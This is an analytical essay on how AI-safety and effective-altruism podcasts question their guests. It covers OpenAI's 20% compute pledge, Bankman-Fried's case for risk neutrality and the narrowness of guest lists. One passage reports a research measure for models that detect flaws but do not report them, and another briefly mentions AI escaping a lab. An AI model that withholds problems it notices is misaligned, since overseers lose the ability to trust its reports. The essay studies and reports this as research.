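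Filan first asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% instead of 5% or 80%. Leike said the company wanted a figure large enough to show that it was serious, but also needed a lot of computing power to keep building leading models. Filan then asked whether OpenAI would keep roughly to that proportion as it obtained more computing power. Leike replied that it depended on how things went. The team might need less than it had been promised or much more, and he was "pretty optimistic" that he could get more if he had a good use for it. Filan then moved on to another topic.

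Wiblin opened with a sceptical listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in more capable AI by much more than its investment in alignment. Wiblin added that 20% of the computing power secured so far might look small in a few years. Leike answered that the figure included everything OpenAI had on order, which was "actually really a lot".

This question was harder than either of Filan's by the measures from the news conferences. It opened with criticism, covered several things at once and invited a yes that would reflect badly on the guest. Filan's "why 20%" was neutrally worded, though formally it was a request for justification.

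Wiblin's next question was an easy one, suggesting that Leike's team might have about the most computing power per person of any team. Leike declined the compliment, saying the computing power was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He also said the right comparison was with other investments in alignment, and that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment. Wiblin asked whether more would be easy to get if the 20% ran out, and Leike said he was fairly confident he could make a strong case for it. Wiblin then asked why the project needed so much.

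Listeners never heard how the computing power compared with OpenAI's other spending, because Leike rejected that comparison as the wrong measure and Wiblin didn't go on to ask for the figure. Despite the difference in wording, the two hosts got much the same answer, which was that Leike expected to get more computing power if he could show a need for it. Neither host asked who would decide whether he had shown that need.

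Leike gave both hosts openings to ask about enforcement. Wiblin could have asked who would stop OpenAI from changing its mind if nobody had forced it to make the promise. Either host might also have asked which other work counted towards the 20%, if the computing power was not only for Leike's team. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people elsewhere in the company were working on aligning its current products. Neither conversation makes clear whether OpenAI could have counted any of the computing power those people used.

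Leike also said that safety audits had to be independent of the company, because people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. Filan could have asked whether anyone independent would check the 20%. Instead he summed up Leike's view that other people should handle governance while the team worked on the technical problem, and Leike agreed.

Wiblin's introduction overstated OpenAI's promise. He told listeners that the company would give "over 20% of their computational resources" to the project, but didn't mention that this covered only the resources it had secured so far. A few minutes later he read out the company's wording, which included that limit. Quoting only the introduction would therefore misstate the promise.

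### If OpenAI didn't listen

Both hosts asked what would happen if the team missed its four-year goal. Filan described a case in which AI had become capable enough but the alignment methods had not worked, and asked, "What happens then?" Leike said the team would have to tell the public, because it was "accountable to that goal". Filan restated this as letting people know and then working out what to do next. Leike admitted that this was "a pretty high-level answer". Filan did not ask to whom the team was accountable or what those people could do if it failed.

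Wiblin went further and asked whether there was a plan for delaying the release of a powerful system if Leike's team thought releasing it was a bad idea. Leike spoke about being honest and getting all the leading companies together, and said he didn't know what would happen. Wiblin replied that this might go wrong if Leike was overconfident about his own work, if OpenAI ignored his warnings for commercial or political reasons, or if the rest of the world went ahead regardless.

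The middle possibility was the most pointed thing either host said about OpenAI's conduct. But Wiblin had put it between two others, told Leike that he didn't want to "heap the weight of the universe" on him, and asked only for "any comments". Leike replied that the decision would not be his alone. He said that OpenAI carried out safety reviews, and that its nonprofit board could refuse to release a system even if there was a commercial reason to release it. He also wanted governments involved. Wiblin did not ask whether the board would really overrule management, and turned to the risk that an AI system might escape from the laboratory.

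Events soon tested what Leike had said about the board and the computing power. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the company agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20%.

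Neither host could fairly be expected to have foreseen this, and a tougher question would hardly have changed what OpenAI did. But Leike's answer might have shown what he believed in July 2023 about who controlled the computing power and what he could do if it didn't arrive. Without that answer, a historian can't tell from these interviews whether he had a guarantee that later failed or had only relied on the company's goodwill.

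### Where Filan did not let go

Filan was much more persistent about the technical plan. Leike's team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to work out how to align smarter systems. Filan pointed out that such a system would have to be creative, good at planning and good at thinking about how AI goes wrong, a combination that might be dangerous. He asked whether there would be any problems left for the system to solve if the team could make it safe.

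Leike called this an empirical question and talked about the order in which AI systems might gain different skills. Filan asked again what the system would need to solve that the team wouldn't already have solved in building it. Leike said he wasn't sure he understood, and offered to go back to the points about creativity and long-term goals. Filan let him, but objected to parts of the answer. Leike had said the system needed only small, self-contained tasks, which Filan thought was hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the research. Filan added that even deciding on the next experiment requires some idea of the larger goal.

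He then asked his original question a third way, as what problems Leike would want the system to solve. This time Leike gave a substantial answer. He said the system would first work out how to align a slightly better version of itself, which would do the same for the next, and so on. The methods that eventually worked for superintelligence would probably look very different from current ones, and Leike said he didn't know what they would be.

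In Wiblin's experience, arguing back and forth mostly leads to repetition. That didn't happen here, probably because Filan changed the question each time instead of restating his own position. Menzies had a similar experience with the former government adviser, whose account shifted whenever Menzies brought up another detail.

Filan also got Leike to withdraw a phrase when they were discussing AI critics that help people find faults in another system's work. Filan worried that people who can't tell a sound criticism from a plausible one might train the critic to be merely plausible. They would then rely on that critic to judge the next one, and the fault would carry over. Leike agreed the concern was valid and proposed measuring it.

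One of Leike's measures compares two of a model's abilities. Researchers train the model to tell good work from work containing a deliberate flaw, and see how often it succeeds. They then ask it to criticise the flawed work and see how often it mentions the flaw. A large gap suggests that the model can detect problems it isn't reporting. Filan objected that the training might teach the model to spot things that people mistake for flaws. Leike replied that researchers would have the "ground truth" (the correct answer) as long as they could trust that the altered version was worse.

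Filan's response was hesitant and even helpful. He guessed there was "some hope" that AI would find it harder to convince people that good work was bad than that bad work was good. But this still left the researchers relying on human judgement, and Leike acknowledged the difficulty, saying, "I probably shouldn't actually use the word ground truth in that setting." Filan's remark would score low on directness and adversarialness under the scheme for news conferences, yet it drew a clearer concession than any of the questions about OpenAI's promise.

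The contrast between Filan's technical questions and his questions about the company is what one would expect from an insider, but it doesn't prove that loyalty held him back. AXRP is about research, and OpenAI's internal politics may simply have seemed off topic. The two interviews were also not fully independent. Wiblin told his listeners that Leike had been on AXRP too, and said he would concentrate on questions from people outside AI safety "in the interest of product differentiation", so he left some topics to Filan.

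### When the host answers for the guest

Follow-up questions do not always increase the pressure. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin read out a question from another listener, who asked what gave OpenAI the right to develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) without democratic input. Leike called it an excellent question and said that humanity should have a say, but that this was not his team's job. Wiblin began his follow-up with "It sounds like you're just on board" and described how companies and democratic politics might work together, and Leike agreed. By then they had dropped the question of what entitled OpenAI to carry on in the meantime.

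Wiblin did follow this with a sharper question, asking whether AI companies would stop if Congress decided the research was too dangerous. Leike answered clearly that they had to obey the law, although the law in question was hypothetical.

At another point, Wiblin asked Leike for the best argument against his own approach. Leike offered several, including that someone who works on alignment at an AI company may face competing incentives if the company wants to release a system. He defended his choice by saying that companies have the newest models and plenty of resources. Wiblin said he didn't share the objection, and compared working at OpenAI to robbing banks because "that's where the money is". He didn't ask how Leike would handle the conflict.

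This exchange supports both sides of the argument about collaborative interviewing. Leike raised a conflict of interest himself, which he might not have done with a host who seemed eager to use it against him. However, Wiblin's reply did not address that conflict. Access to the best models is a good reason to work at OpenAI, but it does not settle what an employee should do when the company wants to release a system too early.

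Wiblin also asked Leike how likely he thought a very bad outcome from AI was. Leike declined to give a number. He said his answer would depend more on his mood than on the state of the world, and that it mattered more to find ways of improving the odds. Wiblin then offered his own guess of more than 10% and less than 90%. "Yeah. That's probably the range I would give too," Leike said. Anyone who quotes Leike's estimate as 10% to 90% is quoting a range that Wiblin supplied.

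## Finding the assumptions that host and guest share

A host can only question claims he notices, so he may never ask about an assumption he shares with the guest. Scoring his questions won't reveal that assumption. The reader has to work out what is missing from the guest's argument.

One way to find shared assumptions is to take a conclusion the guest reaches, write down each premise it depends on as a separate sentence, and mark the ones the guest gave a reason for in the transcript. Many of the unmarked premises will be harmless, since nobody can defend everything in two hours. The last step is therefore to check whether an informed critic had disputed any of them before the recording date. If so, the host could have asked about it. Criticism written only afterwards is weaker evidence that the host missed a question, but it is still useful to a reader deciding whether to believe the guest.

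### Sam Bankman-Fried's case for taking risks

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was worth tens of billions of dollars by early 2022 and planned to give most of it away, partly to AI safety. Rob Wiblin interviewed him that February for 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022), released in April. Wiblin introduced him to listeners as the biggest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (those meant to benefit the distant future). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

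About six minutes into the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked why he had taken such a risky route to doing good. Written out as premises, with the gaps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. He wants to do as much good as possible.
2. Twice as much good is twice as valuable, however much good he has already done.
3. Donors could spend at least $100 billion before they ran out of good things to fund.
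4. Until then, each extra dollar does about as much good as the one before.
5. A bet that fails leaves him with nothing to give, but does no other damage.
6. Other donors won't lose their money at the same time.

If all six are true, he should be *risk neutral* about money, which means choosing whatever brings in the most on average, even if he might end up with nothing.

Bankman-Fried stated the first two premises openly. He gave reasons for the $100 billion, such as the size of government budgets and the billion dollars a year it might take to reduce the harm from a single tropical disease. But a donor who still has things to fund may have to fund worse ones, and he gave no reason to think that the hundredth billion would do as much good as the first. In this exchange, he didn't mention damage to other people or the fortunes of other donors.

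Wiblin then finished Bankman-Fried's argument. When it comes to doing good, he said, "you don't hit declining returns like that at all", though he added that he meant the sums any one person could make. "So you kind of want to just be risk neutral." His example was a $10 billion bet with equal chances of becoming $20 billion or nothing. Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

The example doesn't work. The bet is worth $10 billion on average, which is what the donor already has, so a risk-neutral person would have no reason to take it. If extra money becomes even slightly less useful the more the donor has, the bet is a bad one. Wiblin seems to have noticed this while speaking, because he added, "Maybe that's an even bet", but he didn't withdraw the point.

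Other people in effective altruism had made similar arguments. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes an 80,000 Hours argument that helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one, so high-risk options can make more sense for altruists. It also quotes an EA Forum claim that altruists should be close to risk neutral, followed immediately by a concession that returns may diminish somewhat.

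Before FTX collapsed, critics could be found within effective altruism. Paul Christiano and Brian Tomasik, both well known in the movement, had written as early as 2013 about donors whose fortunes rise and fall together. In 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article on how people trying to do good accidentally make things worse. Wiblin cited all of this after the collapse.

### A billion dollars for certain

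In the written description of the episode, Wiblin described a donor choosing between $1 billion to give away for certain and a 10% chance of $15 billion. He wrote that the donor should take the gamble, which is worth $1.5 billion on average, and called this approach "totally rational".

Whether that is right depends on how much money the cause already has. The calculation below is only an illustration. It uses round numbers and assumes that the benefit grows with the natural logarithm of a cause's total funding, so each doubling adds the same amount of good. If the cause has *F* billion dollars, the certain billion adds ln((*F* + 1)/*F*), and the gamble adds 0.1 × ln((*F* + 15)/*F*) on average.

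| Funding the cause already has | $1 billion for certain | 10% chance of $15 billion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.69 | 0.28 | Certain sum |
| $5 billion | 0.18 | 0.14 | Certain sum |
| $20 billion | 0.049 | 0.056 | Gamble |
| $46 billion | 0.022 | 0.028 | Gamble |

The gamble becomes the better choice once the cause already has about $11.5 billion. In a small field, the first extra billion transforms what people can do and the fifteenth adds much less, so the possible gain doesn't justify a 90% chance of getting nothing. In a large field, even $15 billion is a modest addition, and the gamble is better because its average payoff is higher. Asking "How much does this cause have already?" would have exposed the missing premise.

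Half an hour into the interview, Wiblin quoted an estimate by his colleague Benjamin Todd that donors had committed $46 billion to philanthropy in the style of effective altruism. The gamble wins at that level of funding, but the figure includes global poverty and animal welfare as well as the more neglected fields that Bankman-Fried said he cared about most. Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, later guessed that $15 billion would increase the resources in those fields more than twofold and perhaps as much as fivefold. If he meant that the new total would be two to five times the old one, the fields had between about $4 billion and $15 billion, and whether the gamble wins depends on where in that range the true figure lies.

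Wiblin also relied on declining returns elsewhere in the interview. When he argued that effective altruists should give money away faster, he said that the marginal project in ten years' time would be "noticeably more mediocre". Later he said that Bankman-Fried had long been more optimistic than others, "including me", about how much money these fields could use. Bankman-Fried replied that he could identify $10 billion of projects in biosecurity and a few billion dollars a year of useful spending overall, but that he would be a little surprised if donors could spend $10 billion a year really well. Both men accepted that each extra dollar would eventually do less good, but they didn't return to what this meant for the gamble.

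Wiblin recalled that the framework 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems implies a logarithmic curve if the tractability of a problem stays fixed. But that curve may overstate how quickly returns diminish. On any curve, the certain sum is the better choice only if $15 billion would do less than ten times as much good as $1 billion. Misha Yagudin estimated in a comment on Wiblin's post that, for this to be true, the usefulness of an extra dollar would have to fall at least threefold by the time a donor had spent the $15 billion. He doubted that it would, partly because Open Philanthropy's standard for global health grants hadn't changed drastically when its funds did.

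Yagudin's threshold is about right if usefulness per dollar falls linearly. Wiblin had written that the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first, and a fall to exactly half would still favour the gamble. But he had other grounds for caution, and replied that there was a plausible case for either choice. They were arguing about a number, and the host and guest could have done the same in the February interview.

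### Another host's test

A month before Wiblin's recording, the economist Tyler Cowen had tested a different premise in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. He asked whether a strict utilitarian should be risk neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and whether he would keep playing it double or nothing.

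Each round raises the average number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds, the average is about 1.2, but there is only a roughly 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise none are left. This is a version of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which following a rule that looks sensible for one bet leads to a series of bets that almost certainly ends in ruin. Bankman-Fried questioned whether the second Earth would really add value, then accepted the game. When Cowen asked what the chance was of anything being left, he said the game might also lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

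Cowen asked about the value of good outcomes, while Wiblin's numbers were about dollars. Someone could accept Cowen's game and still refuse to gamble with a foundation's money, because the last few billion dollars would do less good. So Cowen didn't test the premise that Wiblin missed. But he pushed a principle his guest held until most listeners would object, and historians now know how far Bankman-Fried was willing to follow it. Cowen didn't need to be hostile to do this. He had opened by calling Bankman-Fried perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away.

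### What Wiblin said he had believed

The description attracted little attention until the journalist Matt Yglesias criticised it after the collapse. On 25 November 2022, Wiblin replied that he entirely agreed with Yglesias. He wrote that returns to money are not linear at large scales and fall faster in niche fields. Organisations also grow to match the funding they expect, so a donor who loses everything can leave other people's work unfunded and do more harm than if he had never given. Wiblin regretted not asking about this, so an editor can't have cut the question.

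A commenter posting as "pseudonym" found this hard to reconcile with what 80,000 Hours had published. The commenter asked how Wiblin could have called risk neutrality about dollars totally rational for the sake of simplicity if he had always thought it was "severely misguided". The commenter also asked what else 80,000 Hours had simplified into something its staff did not believe.

Wiblin answered that he had held the cautious view for as long as he could remember. By "totally rational" he had meant thinking in terms of expected value (each outcome's probability multiplied by how good it is), not maximising dollars. He said he had wanted to explain that idea to listeners who were new to it, more than 99.9% of whom would never handle billions, and that anyone who did would have advisers. He also said that colleagues rarely checked the substance of episode write-ups, which were probably the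 only material on the site not checked in this way. Interviews and their write-ups had never set out the staff's considered positions, he said, and he hoped the interview itself would supply the subtlety that a short description lacked.

The commenter replied that in this case it hadn't. Another commenter, davidc, had already posted the exchange about risk neutrality, which Wiblin called "not our finest moment".

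Wiblin's point about small donors is sound. For someone choosing between $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million, the field barely changes size either way, and Wiblin would still take the gamble. But his example used billions and appeared in the description of an interview with a billionaire, so his simplification left out the caveat where it mattered most.

Some evidence from the time suggests that Wiblin did hold the cautious view. He had told Bankman-Fried in February that he was less optimistic about how much money these fields could use, and he hedged the remark about declining returns when he made it. This makes his later account more believable, but it also makes the recording harder to use. Wiblin stated the argument himself rather than just letting a guest's claim pass, yet he apparently didn't believe it at the scale he described. So while the interview is good evidence that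 the argument sounded acceptable to an effective altruist audience in April 2022, it is poor evidence of what Wiblin thought.

Wiblin couldn't recall anyone criticising the passage before the crash, but that doesn't prove the audience agreed with it. One commenter, davidc, wrote that he had briefly thought while listening that so much risk neutrality made no sense, and had told nobody. Another, Linch, had generally assumed that the average interview contained at least one egregious mistake.

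### FTX's money and 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours was then part of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. In 2023 the charity's British and American arms agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That total doesn't show how much had arrived by the February recording or how much was for 80,000 Hours. FTX was not the organisation's main funder. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* credits Coefficient Giving with more than £20 million over the years, far more than any other donor.

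The personal ties were closer. The Future Fund, FTX's main program for longtermist grants, began in the month of the recording and gave away around $100 million before it closed. Its team included William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the EA Forum. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had been an early guest on the podcast. Wiblin had seen a draft of the foundation's website before the interview, and in his introduction he told listeners where to apply for its money.

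He also vouched for his guest. When he raised the suspicion that Bankman-Fried wouldn't give his fortune away, he began by saying "I know what you're like, Sam", and then offered Bankman-Fried's lack of interest in yachts and fast cars as a reason to trust him. This was another shared assumption, and a stranger would have been less likely to make it.

Wiblin was more sceptical about cryptocurrency, where he and his guest did not start from the same beliefs. He asked whether amateurs should be trading actively at all, whether a blockchain could hold the world's messages, and whether anyone outside finance had yet made something useful with the technology. Bankman-Fried conceded that there were basically no current examples. So friendship alone can't explain why Wiblin challenged him less on risk.

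After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours began removing passages that held Bankman-Fried up as a positive example but left up discussions of him, as it explained in *Regarding the collapse of FTX*. It kept the episode online with a notice above the transcript, and Wiblin recorded a new introduction on 1 December 2022. The notice withdraws the praise of Bankman-Fried's career without mentioning the argument about risk, though the episode's entry in podcast apps does point to Wiblin's clarifications. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours called featuring him a mistake and described how it had changed some of its careers advice. Wiblin said only that "we'll see" whether the unchecked write-ups would continue.

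### Would an outsider have caught it?

Plenty of journalists with no stake in effective altruism also missed the fraud, and it would be unfair to expect a podcast host to have uncovered it. Some of the press also had ties to Bankman-Fried. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) disclosed that his family foundation had awarded $200,000 to the section of the site that published the article. A few people did turn down his money. The trustees of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, rejected a grant after due diligence, its founder told Fortune (2022), but he didn't say why.

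This is a good defence of Wiblin on Bankman-Fried's conduct, because no interview question was likely to reveal what FTX was doing with its customers' deposits. It does not cover the argument for risk neutrality, which Wiblin could have tested without documents or informants. He knew the objections, and his colleagues had published some of them.

The benefit of a better question is also easy to exaggerate. One commenter, Sam Elder, thought Wiblin should have asked whether listeners should expect news of FTX's bankruptcy, given its founder's taste for double-or-nothing bets. Wiblin had asked something close to this about 15 minutes in, when he wanted to know the odds that Bankman-Fried would end up giving less than $1 billion because "things really fall apart". Bankman-Fried put them below 10%. Wiblin didn't ask what would then happen to the people relying on the money, a question that might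 have led grant recipients to plan for losing it. Even a full answer would have been about bad luck in business, whereas Wiblin himself wrote that the reported misuse of other people's money was far worse than a coin flip that came up tails.

### Premises about AI

AI safety hosts and guests also share assumptions about their own subject. Later in the same interview, Wiblin said capable people who wanted to make AI more reliable should have all the funding they needed if their work was broadly sensible, and Bankman-Fried basically agreed. Neither asked whether some of that work might also speed up dangerous AI, a question Michaël Trazzi asked Owain Evans in 2024.

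More recently, in the August 2026 episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Eli Lifland what research early-career listeners should take up. Although they had discussed the speed of the transition earlier, this part of the conversation assumes that someone starting out in 2026 still has time to affect the outcome. That is far from obvious if superhuman AI could arrive within a few years, as *AI 2027* describes. A listener who accepts the short timeline should want to know which projects could produce useful results in time, while one who rejects it might ask whether AI safety is the right field to enter at all.

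Filan did challenge a premise behind many short timelines when he interviewed David Rein of METR in September 2025. People who expect powerful AI soon often point to the rapid growth in METR's time horizons, but this growth supports their forecast only if the time a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for a machine. Filan questioned this premise with his example of multiplication and differential equations, so Rein had to defend the measure instead of just reporting the trend. Lifland's group used such trends in its forecasts, so a reader who writes out the premises of its argument can mark this one as contested and find Rein's defence in the transcript.

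## Measuring how narrow the choice of guests is

If a host misses a shared assumption, the next guest may still dispute it, but only if the show invites people who would. Critics often call these shows' guest lists narrow without saying how narrow, or compared with what. Simple counts make the complaint easier to test.

### Three measures

The *employer share* is the percentage of a show's guest appearances made by people from one employer. If an organisation's staff made 6 of a show's 60 guest appearances, its share is 10%.

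The *effective number of employers* turns all those shares into a single figure. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Squaring each employer's share of the guests gives large employers most of the weight. If three employers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the guests, the result is 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, which means the show is about as varied as one that draws equally on 2.6 employers. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

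The *overlap* between two shows is the number of guests who have been on both, divided by the number who have been on either. Two shows with ten guests each and five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or a third.

The counts in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named. They cover only new interviews, not rebroadcasts, compilations or solo episodes by a host. Guests are counted under their employer at about the time of the interview, and doctoral students under their university or research group. Each independent researcher counts as a separate employer.

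### What the counts give

At the end of June 2026, Filan listed 58 episodes of AXRP, with 60 guest appearances by 56 people. Vanessa Kosoy, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger and Caspar Oesterheld had each been on twice. The list seldom names employers, so the coding relies on public information about the guests' careers, not on the episode introductions. The AXRP figures are therefore approximate.

The 80,000 Hours figures cover January to early April 2026, when the show released nine new interviews with ten guests. 80,000 Hours gives most of the guests' employers in the episode descriptions.

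| | AXRP, December 2020 to June 2026 | 80,000 Hours Podcast, January to early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guest appearances | 60 | 10 |
| Largest employer share | CHAI, about 10% | Carnegie Endowment, 20% |
| Effective number of employers | about 25 | 8.3 |
| Chance that two appearances share an employer | about 2.4% | 2.2% |

The effective number can't be higher than the number of guests, so the choice of guests looks narrower over a short period. The last row is based on picking two appearances at random, which mostly avoids this problem. The 80,000 Hours figure still depends on a single pair, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who were interviewed together.

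Some guests are hard to assign to one employer. Scott Aaronson was a professor at the University of Texas on leave at OpenAI when he appeared on AXRP, and Neel Nanda was moving to Google DeepMind around the time of his episode. Counting doubtful cases like these under the larger employer reduces AXRP's effective number from about 25 to about 22. Richard Moulange's later secondment to the British government doesn't change this number, because no other guest came from either employer.

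Neither show looks narrow when measured by its guests' employers. AXRP's first three guests all came from CHAI, so its effective number of employers started at one, but that number has since risen a great deal.

But people in this field move between a fairly small set of organisations, and the employer count treats each move as added variety. Barnes counts once for OpenAI and once for METR. Wiblin interviewed Ajeya Cotra in October 2025, and she counts for METR, although she was previously a researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving.

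Joint papers would reveal more of these ties. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the fields of AI safety and AI ethics by linking co-authors. It covers 4,564 authors, after leaving out anyone with only one paper. A similar map of a podcast's guests could show whether people from 25 employers form 25 separate groups of co-authors or only three or four.

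Thirteen of AXRP's 56 guests, nearly a quarter, had also been on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, including Paul Christiano, Katja Grace, Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris. The July 2026 index from 80,000 Hours has 205 names, or 203 without the hosts Wiblin and Rodriguez, so the two shows had 246 different guests between them. The 13 shared guests are about 5% of that total, but this figure is less informative because the 80,000 Hours list is so much longer. It could not have passed 28% even if every AXRP guest had been on both shows.

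### Guests who don't expect a catastrophe

A guest's employer is weak evidence of the guest's opinions, so guests who reject the view that advanced AI threatens human survival need a separate count. A strict rule would include only people who have argued in public that the danger is not serious. Many guests have never said what they think, so this count would be a minimum number of skeptics, and another coder might well classify one or two guests differently.

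At least four of the 203 people in the 80,000 Hours index meet the rule. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years against the idea that an AI system could suddenly overtake everyone else. Bryan Caplan, another economist, bet that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2030. Tyler Cowen has argued against letting fears of extinction slow AI down, and the roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks talk of machines surpassing and replacing people is badly exaggerated.

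Those four make up about 2% of the guests, and listeners hear even less disagreement than that. Wiblin interviewed Hanson about hidden motives, Caplan about education and Cowen about economic growth. Only Goldberg's episode, about why robots remain so limited, was close to the subject.

Nobody on AXRP's list clearly meets the strict rule. Quintin Pope comes closest. Some months after his 2023 episode, he co-wrote an essay that argued AI is easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. Aaronson has explained at length why he is not terrified of AI, and Filan called their episode "'Reform' AI Alignment", after Aaronson's name for his own milder school of thought. Both men worked on AI safety, so they thought the danger deserved some attention, even though they doubted how large it was.

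This measure gives a much narrower range of guests than the employer count does. A show can interview people from 25 organisations, almost none of whom think its subject is a mistake.

### How someone gets invited

In the Georgetown conversation released by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris said they didn't aim for famous guests. Wiblin agreed when Aaron Bergman described their approach as screening people in advance instead of grilling them on air. Wiblin and Harris also said that each quarter they planned which topics to cover and looked for gaps.

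They passed over most politicians and serving leaders, and were wary of anything very topical because they wanted episodes to stay interesting for years. Interviews with Wiblin's friends were often audience favourites.

Wiblin acknowledged that his own opinions affected his choice of guests. He tends to favour markets, and he regretted not having found more guests who could argue against them, perhaps from a socialist position. He thought this was because he didn't find those arguments very persuasive, so he struggled to find anyone he expected to persuade him. One exception was the economist Mushtaq Khan, who favours more government intervention than Wiblin does and whom Wiblin found compelling.

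If a host invites people he expects to find persuasive, an average defender of his own view will sound sensible to him and an average critic will sound wrong, so critics have to be exceptional to get on. The show can then become one-sided without anyone deciding to exclude them. Wiblin was talking about economics, but the same thing could easily happen with AI.

A missing subject doesn't always reflect the host's opinion. Harris said people might reasonably wonder why the show had never done an episode on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The team had been inviting researchers, who wanted to wait about a year until their work was further along. Someone who looked only at the archive might have concluded that 80,000 Hours didn't care about the subject.

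### The 80% that Harris hoped to avoid

When Bergman asked whether the show had covered anything too much, Wiblin thought people might be surprised by how little it had covered AI, and said that if anything it had done too much on pandemics. Harris said the quarterly planning should keep them from making the mistake of waking up one day and asking, "Were 80% of our episodes in the last year on AI?"

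By 2025 the show had roughly reached that level. Its year-end round-up has 22 segments, one for each episode the team counted for that year, and 17 of them (77%) are about AI. The 17 include Holden Karnofsky on what AI regulators could learn from campaigns for farm animals, which someone else might code differently. Excluding a segment in which the two hosts discuss pregnancy with each other, the share is 17 of 21 (81%).

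The share hardly changed at the start of 2026. Seven of the nine new interviews up to early April (78%) were about AI. The exceptions were Samuel Charap on a ceasefire in Ukraine and James Smith on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Will MacAskill's interview on the character of AI systems, which 80,000 Hours released later in April, brings the count to eight of ten. With so few episodes, one more interview about Ukraine would have moved the figure by several points, so it is best to treat the two years as about the same.

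Over the show's whole run, the proportion is far lower. The index lists 90 of 277 episodes under AI, about a third, and these figures include the recent AI-heavy years.

The choice of what to count matters here too, because old recordings make the range of new guests look wider than it was. Between the 2025 round-up and Wiblin's April commentary on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, the feed carried 18 items, and only 11 (61%) were about AI. Of the seven on other subjects, four were rebroadcasts, about linguistics, cancer, slavery and mental health, and one was a compilation of past guests on global poverty.

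80,000 Hours had decided to concentrate on AI, and the podcast's team expected about 80% of the show to be about it. In 2021, Harris had objected to drifting into such a focus without noticing, but this choice was deliberate. He also argued that hearing the same way of thinking applied to social media or criminal justice teaches listeners how to use it on a problem the show has never covered, and that reason for variety still applies.

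On the EA Forum, one critic took the new focus as a sign that the organisation thought it had finished comparing the world's problems. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, agreed that there were some worrying signs of this and said she would like more research comparing problems. But she thought it was hard to stay open to changing course while focusing on a chosen aim enough to achieve anything.

The shift makes trends in the archive easy to misread. A graph of how often guests mention AI would rise steeply in the 2020s, but the rise would reflect both what people were thinking and whom the team had decided to invite. To separate the two, a reader could follow guests who appeared both before and after the shift, such as Toby Ord or MacAskill, and see how much their own interests had changed.

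### Is the field itself closed?

A narrow guest list might simply reflect a narrow field. The best-known academic argument that the field is narrow is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the internet studies journal First Monday. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group decides what counts as knowledge.

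Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where the community forms its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. This list comes from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, where Ahmed presented the work in progress. The researchers' main claim is that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthen each other. A newcomer might find the forums through a career adviser, learn there which forecasts to take seriously, and enter a prize competition that rewards work on the same questions.

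80,000 Hours gives career advice, so its podcast is part of the process that Ahmed describes. A guest explains why a problem matters, a listener changes jobs to work on it, and a few years later that listener may be a guest.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to give a close-knit community much more influence. She was especially curious about how outsiders became involved. Some computer science professors had taken FTX money to get out of a semester's teaching and considered it an ordinary grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. She also kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

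The research convincingly describes how ideas circulate, but it doesn't measure how many members disagree with each other or how often an outsider's objection changes anyone's mind. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which summarises the findings, refers to a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and to a risk of monoculture, but doesn't claim that a monoculture exists.

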